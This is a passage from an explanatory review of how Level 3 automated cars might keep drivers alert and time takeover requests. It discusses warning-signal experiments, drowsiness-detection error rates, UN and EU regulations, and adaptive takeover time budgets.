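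Cool air, bright light, scent or a vibrating seat would also leave the eyes and hands free. The music experiments show why asking drivers whether they like such a stimulus or feel fresher isn't enough. Drivers can feel the cold and still grow sleepy, and a stimulus that wakes them at first may lose its effect after twenty minutes. A useful test would last nearly an hour, track the driver's sleepiness throughout, end with a takeover and include a comparison group without the stimulus.

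### Getting the request noticed

A takeover request can rouse a driver only if the driver perceives it. In their review, Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which some drivers overlooked purely visual requests, especially when looking at another task. Because of late detection, the time by which 95% of drivers had reacted rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds, a far larger effect than any achieved with music or a quiz. They recommend combining sound, sight or touch so that a driver who misses one signal still gets another.

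*Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving* reports that people were less susceptible to sounds during automated driving than when the car was stationary. An extra listening task seemed to make them more susceptible to some sounds but may have slowed their reactions. If so, audiobooks and conversation could make drivers more likely to hear a takeover request without making them quicker to act on it.

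### A more urgent request

A more urgent takeover request might produce a stronger burst of arousal once the driver has heard it. Higher-pitched, faster-repeating sounds shortened takeover times in the 2023 experiment on angry drivers. But Hu and Hu found that shortening the gaps between pulses also makes people more stressed.

Befelein tested urgent and calm takeover requests on 44 drivers who were playing Tetris on a tablet. A broken-down car appeared 8 seconds ahead, with the next lane free. The urgent request combined a warning tone with a voice telling the driver to take over immediately. The calm one used a gong and a voice saying that the driver should take control soon. A third group got the urgent version only at the first and eighth takeovers. At those two takeovers, drivers could win money in the game and had to pack the tablet into its box. At the other six, they could not win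 money and could just lay the tablet down.

| Requests | First takeover | Second to seventh | Eighth takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always urgent | 5.5 s | 3.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Always calm | 6.9 s | 4.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Urgent at the first and eighth only | 5.0 s | 4.8 s | 5.5 s |

Each time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. At the first takeover, two groups had received identical urgent requests, so the half-second difference between them must be due to chance. Together they averaged about 5.3 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the group that received a calm request. Drivers in that group had little more than a second left before the obstacle when they first reacted.

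This large effect may have little to do with arousal. One voice told drivers to act now and the other told them they could wait, and drivers may simply have believed what they heard. Befelein also excluded nine drivers who had not packed the tablet away properly, although giving up on packing it is arguably the best response to an obstacle 8 seconds away.

In Befelein's study, drivers who had heard seven urgent requests reacted to the eighth in 5.3 seconds, slightly sooner than drivers hearing an urgent request for only the second time. This does not support his expectation that an alarm that always sounded urgent would quickly lose its effect, although people do stop reacting to alarms that turn out not to matter. Eight takeovers within an hour may be too few for the effect to wear off, and practice could have hidden some of the loss. The mixed scheme did have another advantage, since drivers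 used more of the available time to finish what they were doing when there was no hurry.

Faster reactions can again come with worse driving. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanghavi's team in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning, but drove most safely and with least effort with 7. A very loud or sudden sound might also startle drivers, making them flinch involuntarily before they decide anything. If a driver's hand is on the wheel, the flinch could register as a very fast takeover. Reaction times alone can't separate this from a deliberate response, and Befelein did not measure startle. Di Stasi found that only neutral warning sounds reduced collisions, which is another reason for caution.

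Telling the driver what to do is an alternative to making the signal more intense. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026), 45 people watched videos of a moving car and responded with buttons. Some cues revealed whether they would have to change speed or lane, while others only announced that a task was coming. People responded about 40 milliseconds faster after the informative cues and made no more errors. The advantage fell from 50 to 37 milliseconds if an unrelated word task interrupted them after the cue, as a ringing phone might.

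The gain is small, but the participants were alert, watching the screen and choosing between simple responses. A driver looking up from a book has much more to work out, so information might save more time in a car. It would also help the driver choose the right action, which a louder tone cannot do.

### An earlier and gentler warning

When a car can predict a takeover well in advance, it can start with something milder than an alarm. Kim, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Beeps*, tried this with soundscapes, which change sounds already in the car. Their 24 drivers did a memory task on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards fog. From 30 to 10 seconds before the car reached its limit, the background music faded, the road noise grew louder, both happened, or neither did, depending on the condition. A countdown was visible in every condition, and beeps sounded for the last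 10 seconds.

With both changes together, drivers first looked at the road 14.3 seconds after the soundscape began, compared with 19.6 seconds when the sound stayed the same. They took over after 18.5 seconds instead of 21.7. Neither change alone shortened these times significantly.

The beeps began at 20 seconds, so without a soundscape the average driver looked up just before them and took over 1.7 seconds after they started. With the soundscape, the average driver took over before the beeps began. The time between looking up and taking over also doubled, from about 2 seconds to about 4. Kim and colleagues argue that drivers with the soundscape could assess the road before acting, whereas the beeps prompted a quick response that may not have involved understanding the situation.

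Drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher with the combined soundscape and preferred it to the unchanged sound. The researchers did not measure how well people drove afterwards, so it is uncertain whether the extra 2 seconds made the takeover safer. Some drivers did not notice the changes, and a few found them annoying.

The experiment compared an early warning soundscape followed by an alarm with a silent countdown followed by an alarm. Everyone who waited long enough heard the same beeps, so it did not test the soundscape as a replacement for the alarm. A plain tone played when the soundscape began might have worked as well. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pulsing tone 20 seconds before the limit made takeovers safer but annoyed drivers.

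The road noise in the "gentle" soundscape rose to 78 decibels, louder than the beeps at 65. The soundscape was mild because it came on gradually and sounded familiar, and drivers did not rate it as significantly more urgent or stressful than the unchanged sound.

Music can also carry information. *Manipulating music to communicate automation reliability* describes a simulator experiment with 36 drivers in which the pitch of background music indicated the automation's current reliability. Drivers who heard these changes monitored the road more, responded visually sooner to takeover requests, and steered better in a takeover that needed a large manoeuvre than drivers who got no such feedback. In both experiments, the sound helped by signalling when to pay attention, which a playlist can't do. Kim's team review several studies in which coloured ambient lighting worked in the same way. The lighting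 shortened takeovers by showing drivers what the automation was doing, so it is not evidence that light keeps people awake.

Gradual and sharp warnings can also be combined. In Tomzig's sleep experiment, the tone sounded every 5 seconds and became continuous only for the last 5 of the 30 seconds. The average driver had taken over well before then, so the continuous tone was a backup for the slowest drivers. If they still didn't respond, the car stopped.

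### Arousal before the request or at it

Changing the takeover request has better support than stimulating the driver throughout the journey, at least for speeding up takeovers. Sound, urgency and early warning have each shortened response times by a second or more in some experiments, without occupying the driver for the preceding hour. The evidence for stimulation during the drive comes largely from the 50-minute quiz, and a hand-held device could cancel its benefit.

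Jarosch's team confirmed that the quiz kept drivers more awake, but neither Befelein's nor Kim's team measured whether changing the takeover request made drivers more aroused. An urgent voice may instead work by changing how much time drivers think they have, and an early warning may work by giving them more time.

Kim and colleagues review an experiment in which drivers took over better and showed less physiological stress with a two-stage warning than with a single one. This suggests that a better takeover request can even lower arousal.

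A burst of arousal also fades quickly, and it was not enough for the drivers whom Tomzig's team woke from medium or deep sleep. A well-timed request may be enough for a driver who is awake but absorbed in a book, but if the driver is falling asleep, the car would have to act before the request to leave enough time to wake up properly.

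## Whether a car should aim at a level of arousal

A car with a driver monitoring system could try to change the driver's arousal so that the driver is ready whenever a takeover request comes. It could aim to raise arousal as far as possible, hold it near a supposed best level, or only keep the driver above a minimum level of alertness.

These aims require very different sensing. Raising every driver's arousal requires no measurement, whereas holding a driver at the best level requires accurate measurement of both drowsiness and agitation. Enforcing a minimum only requires the car to recognise drivers who are close to sleep.

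### A maximum, a best level or a minimum

The simplest aim is to raise arousal as far as possible, which might help drowsy drivers but could impair others. Several experiments found that drowsy drivers took over more slowly, and Du's excited students were no slower than the calm ones. The angry taxi drivers, however, were slower and also drove worse afterwards, which takeover time doesn't measure. Nobody can stay fully alert for an hour, and drivers would probably switch off a car that kept trying to excite them.

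A best level sounds more sensible, because the car would rouse a dozing driver and calm a furious one. But nobody has shown where performance peaks in takeovers, or whether it peaks at all. Suppose that it does, and that performance follows the simple curve used earlier, falling by $k(a - a^*)^2$ when arousal $a$ differs from the best level $a^*$. If the car tries to move the driver to the best level but misses by an error $e$, the loss becomes $ke^2$. Intervening therefore helps only if

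$$|e| < |a - a^*|$$

The error $e$ includes mistakes in reading the driver, locating that driver's peak and predicting the effect of the music or alarm. On a scale from 0 to 10 with the peak at 5, suppose the car typically misses by 2 points. For a driver at 1, intervening cuts the loss from $16k$ to $4k$. For a driver at 4, it raises the loss from $k$ to $4k$. So even if the inverted U is real, a car with crude sensors should leave most drivers alone and intervene only at the extremes.

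Of the three, enforcing a minimum level of arousal has the strongest case. Low alertness is common in automated driving. In UDV's simulator, half of the well-rested people were moderately tired after about 35 minutes. The harm is also least disputed when drivers are close to sleep, where a few very slow responses can cause most of the crashes. Drivers who are nearly asleep also show visible signs, as their eyes close for longer and longer.

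The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the minimum level of arousal. Kreuzmair's drivers reacted more slowly only as they fell asleep, while Jarosch's bored drivers reacted more slowly without being that sleepy. Keeping drivers above the minimum can also cause problems, since a quiz distracts them and an alarm may startle them. And a fully alert driver can still be unprepared if they are holding a tablet in both hands. These are good reasons to set the minimum low and choose the response carefully, but not to let drivers fall asleep.

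Extremely high arousal is harder to address. A car might be designed to calm an enraged driver, but a fast heartbeat alone doesn't show that a driver is angry. In *Multidimensional Assessment*, drivers' own ratings of their arousal predicted quick first responses, but drivers gave these ratings after the takeover, too late for a car to use.

### How well cars can detect drowsiness

There is no single error rate for drowsiness detection. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies but did not pool their results, because the studies defined driver states differently and tested them in very different settings. The studies also reported different measures, including accuracy, F1 scores and sensitivity (the share of drowsy drivers that a system detects).

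Only 12 of the 85 studies dealt directly with Level 3 driving. Of the rest, 20 tested vigilance in laboratories or simulators, 49 used tasks meant to approximate the demands of driving, and four were reviews. Wu's team call for longer tests on real roads, so a high accuracy figure from this literature is usually weak evidence about a sleepy person on a motorway at night.

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if few drivers are drowsy. If a share $p$ of drivers are drowsy, the share of alarms that are correct is

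$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

where specificity is the share of alert drivers that the system correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 90%. Early in a trip, when perhaps 50 drivers in 1,000 are drowsy, the system detects 45 of them but also flags 95 alert drivers, so only 32% of its alarms are correct. After 35 idle minutes, when half the drivers may be drowsy, it detects 450 and wrongly flags 50, and 90% of its alarms are correct. A car should therefore take into account how long the driver has been idle as well as what the camera shows.

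False alarms also add up over a journey. If a system checks once a minute and wrongly flags an alert driver 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

assuming that the errors are independent. Errors caused by narrow eyes or sunglasses would instead fall repeatedly on the same people, who would soon learn to ignore the warnings or switch them off.

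Personal baselines would reduce such errors, but they raise a privacy problem because the car must identify the driver to store their usual heart rate or blink pattern between trips. Setting a new baseline on each trip would avoid this, but would miss drivers who are already exhausted when they get in. Heart rhythm can also reveal an illness that the driver has not disclosed, even to an insurer. Eye closure reveals less, which is another advantage of aiming only for a minimum level of arousal.

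### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, the type of Level 3 system that drives on motorways. It allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and "available" to take over.

The car must treat a driver as unavailable unless at least two signs of availability have appeared within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are use of the controls, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movements of the head or body. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver immediately and must request a takeover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could sleep for 45 seconds before the request comes, though manufacturers may make the system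 stricter.

This tests whether the driver is present and not obviously asleep. A driver whose eyes are closing for up to a second at a time may still blink and shift in the seat often enough to pass, and a driver shaking with rage would also pass.

The request must include a visual signal along with sound, vibration or both. Within 4 seconds it must escalate to include a vibration or similar cue that the driver can feel. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the request begins. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a safe stop, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

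For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), with 10 seconds of waiting and then braking at 4 m/s², the limit the car should normally aim to stay within, the distance is at least

$$36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 524 \text{ m}$$

which the car would cover in 14.5 seconds at constant speed. That is twice the 7-second time budget common in simulator experiments.

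A more important difference from those experiments is that the regulation requires the system to keep driving while it waits for the driver, and to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. A driver who did nothing would have hit the wreck in the experiment by Gold's team, but should end up stopped behind it in a car that meets the regulation and is working properly. Responding half a second sooner is worth less in such a car, although failures and sudden hazards can still occur.

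A separate EU drowsiness rule, Delegated Regulation 2021/1341, covers drivers who are steering for themselves and has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Above 70 km/h, the car must warn drivers whose sleepiness is equivalent to step 8 of the Karolinska scale, at which staying awake takes some effort. The approval tests require an average sensitivity of a little over 40%, so a system can miss more than half of the cases and still pass. Such systems can infer drowsiness from how the driver steers, but this method doesn't work when the automation is steering.

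The car suppliers' association CLEPA wants to keep the current drowsiness thresholds in talks on international rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. CLEPA sees no need to add requirements for specificity or for the share of warnings that are correct. Without such requirements, a manufacturer could reach the required sensitivity by warning too often.

The rule on distraction has applied to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) sets out the technical requirements. The car tracks where the driver looks. It must warn a driver who has been looking down, for example at a phone in the lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. Difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds.

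The rule also requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms, forbids the system from using biometric data to identify the driver, and limits continuous recording to the data the system needs to function. However, the official spot check is undemanding because it requires only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard.

| Rule | What the car monitors | When it must react | What this measures |
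|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, before a takeover | Use of the controls, blinks, eye closure, movement | Fewer than two signs of availability in 30 seconds | Presence and signs of sleep |
| UN Regulation No. 157, when the driver takes the wheel | Gaze or head movement | The driver is not attending to the road, mirrors or driving task | Gaze and posture |
| EU drowsiness rule | Usually steering behaviour | Sleepiness at step 8 or above | Signs of sleepiness |
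| European Commission distraction rule | Gaze | Looking down for 3.5 or 6 seconds | Gaze |

None of these rules requires a car to measure arousal over its whole range, from sleep to strong excitement. The distraction warning may switch off when an automated system does all the driving, if that system has its own suitable driver monitoring. A Level 3 driver may look at a screen for half an hour, so a warning after 3.5 seconds would make no sense.

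In June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The rules also cover systems that rely on a driver as a fallback. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, these systems must check that the driver is ready before handing over, and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. An amendment proposed in May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to gaze towards the area relevant to driving, so readiness again seems to depend partly on where the driver looks.

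### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Private buyers have almost no new Level 3 cars to choose from. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz offered Level 3 in the S-Class and the electric EQS for use in a very narrow range of conditions, but dropped it from the revised S-Class. BMW offered it for a time in the 7 Series and dropped it when it updated the car. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) suggests that too few people wanted a system that worked only at lower speeds.

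These cars let drivers turn away from traffic in certain situations, as long as they could take over on request. Mercedes gave them ten seconds to do so, according to Liang's (2026) Delft doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*.

China approved its first two Level 3 models, the Arcfox Alpha S and a Deepal from Changan, in December 2025. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a pilot fleet of the Arcfox had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October on set routes such as the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport. *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026) adds that private buyers cannot get either model, and that drivers may take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road but must stay ready. That page is a weak source because it is an automated summary of social media posts, but it fits Xinhua's account of a pilot scheme.

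Other manufacturers are still preparing. Volkswagen began testing Level 3 cars in Hefei, China, in 2026, but its permit does not allow it to sell them (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce a system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that lets drivers take their eyes off the road (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

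Mercedes and BMW are turning to hands-free Level 2 systems. Mercedes plans to start introducing one for motorways, at speeds up to 130 km/h, at the end of 2026. Drivers of these cars have as little to do as Level 3 drivers, but they are not allowed to watch a film or play a quiz. Passive fatigue may therefore be a bigger problem for them than for the few people who bought Level 3.

### Fitting the car to the driver

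The car could allow for the driver's state instead of trying to change it. It could request a takeover earlier if the driver is drowsy, or give a driver holding a tablet time to put it down. Liang's thesis develops this idea as "adaptive time budgets".

The case for aiming at a level of arousal is that takeover times vary widely. Liang cites field tests by four manufacturers in California in which drivers took over in 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The people in test vehicles were presumably watching the road, so ordinary Level 3 drivers should vary more. In the meta-analysis by Zhang's team, average times ranged from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds. A fixed time budget that suits a typical driver is too short for some others.

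A time budget has to allow for the slowest drivers, so the spread of their times matters as much as the average. In the earlier worked example, both groups started braking after 2.7 seconds on average, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. It takes 5.1 seconds for 99% of drivers in the steadier group to start braking, and 8.3 seconds in the more variable group. At 120 km/h, hard braking adds another 2.1 seconds, so the two groups need budgets of about 7.2 and 10.4 seconds. The car can use this without predicting anyone's exact takeover time, as long as it can detect conditions in which some drivers will be very slow, such as long idleness and closing eyes.

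Giving everyone a very long budget would be simpler, but Liang points out that drivers may think a takeover request is a false alarm if it comes long before they can see any reason for it, and then pay less attention. An early warning that includes the reason, such as "motorway ends in two minutes", might avoid this.

Adaptive budgets rely on the same imperfect sensors as attempts to control arousal, but their mistakes do less harm. If the car misclassifies an alert driver as drowsy, an adaptive budget makes the driver miss a minute of a film, whereas loud music or an alarm may annoy or startle someone who was ready to drive.

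The car can give the driver extra time only when it can predict the takeover. It can predict an exit or the edge of its operating area from a map, and perhaps bad weather from a forecast. When a load falls off the lorry ahead, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, so the driver cannot have more time than remains at that point. Liang's thesis leaves such emergencies to automated fallback.

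The safe stop is the backup for drivers who don't respond at all. It protects a sleeping driver better than any alarm, but stopping on a motorway is dangerous because the traffic behind has to react. The regulation requires hazard lights during the stop. It also lets systems exceed 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during the stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If the car can't find a better place, it stops in its own lane. A driver who learns that the car will always stop might also worry less about falling asleep.

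### A drowsy driver two minutes from an exit

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) on a motorway, and its automation will end at an exit 4 km ahead, two minutes away. The driver has been watching a film for 50 minutes. The camera detects that the driver's eyes close for up to a second at a time, but the driver still blinks and moves, so counts as available.

A car that did only what the UN regulation requires could let most of those two minutes pass before asking the driver to take over. It would need 333 metres for the ten seconds it waits for a response and another 139 metres to brake to a stop at 4 m/s², so it could send the request 472 metres before the exit, with about 14 seconds left. If the driver has dozed off by then and needs 16.4 seconds, the average in Tomzig's sleep experiment, the car will have been braking for about six seconds when the driver takes hold of the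 wheel.

A car that adapts to the driver could use the time as follows.

| Time to the exit | Distance left | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 4,000 m | Pauses the film, announces the exit and asks the driver to press a button |
| 90 s | 3,000 m | If the driver has not pressed it, repeats the message more loudly and vibrates the seat |
| 60 s | 2,000 m | Issues the takeover request |
| 56 s | 1,867 m | Makes the request more insistent |
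| 30 s | 1,000 m | If the driver has not taken over, starts a safe stop |

The times before the request are an untested design choice. A minute's notice has some support from *Resync*, where it seemed enough for drivers who had just woken. A driver who takes the wheel after 16.4 seconds has almost 44 seconds left before the exit, and steering and speed usually settle within ten seconds. If nobody responds, the car still has about 860 metres to find a place to stop before it must brake.

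The button press distinguishes a relaxed driver from a sleeping one, which a camera may be unable to do. If the driver presses it promptly and looks up, the request has done no harm. If the driver is fast asleep, two minutes may be too short, because Fraunhofer estimates that a sleeper needs at least that long. The car could then start looking for a stopping place immediately, or slow to 80 km/h so that the remaining 4 km takes about three minutes instead of two.

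Raising arousal is only a small part of this plan. The louder message and the vibration are meant to wake the driver, and the car does not need to estimate the best arousal level or keep the driver stimulated for the previous 50 minutes. The extra time does not cure drowsiness, so a driver who takes over smoothly may still be sleepy on the drive home. The car should therefore also suggest a break, or recommend a rest area before the exit if there is one.

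If the camera had missed the drowsiness, the driver might have had only ten seconds to respond before the car began a safe stop. If a load falling from a lorry had caused the takeover, the driver would not have had the two minutes. The car would have had to brake or swerve by itself, and a driver who was already awake would have been more useful than one just waking up.
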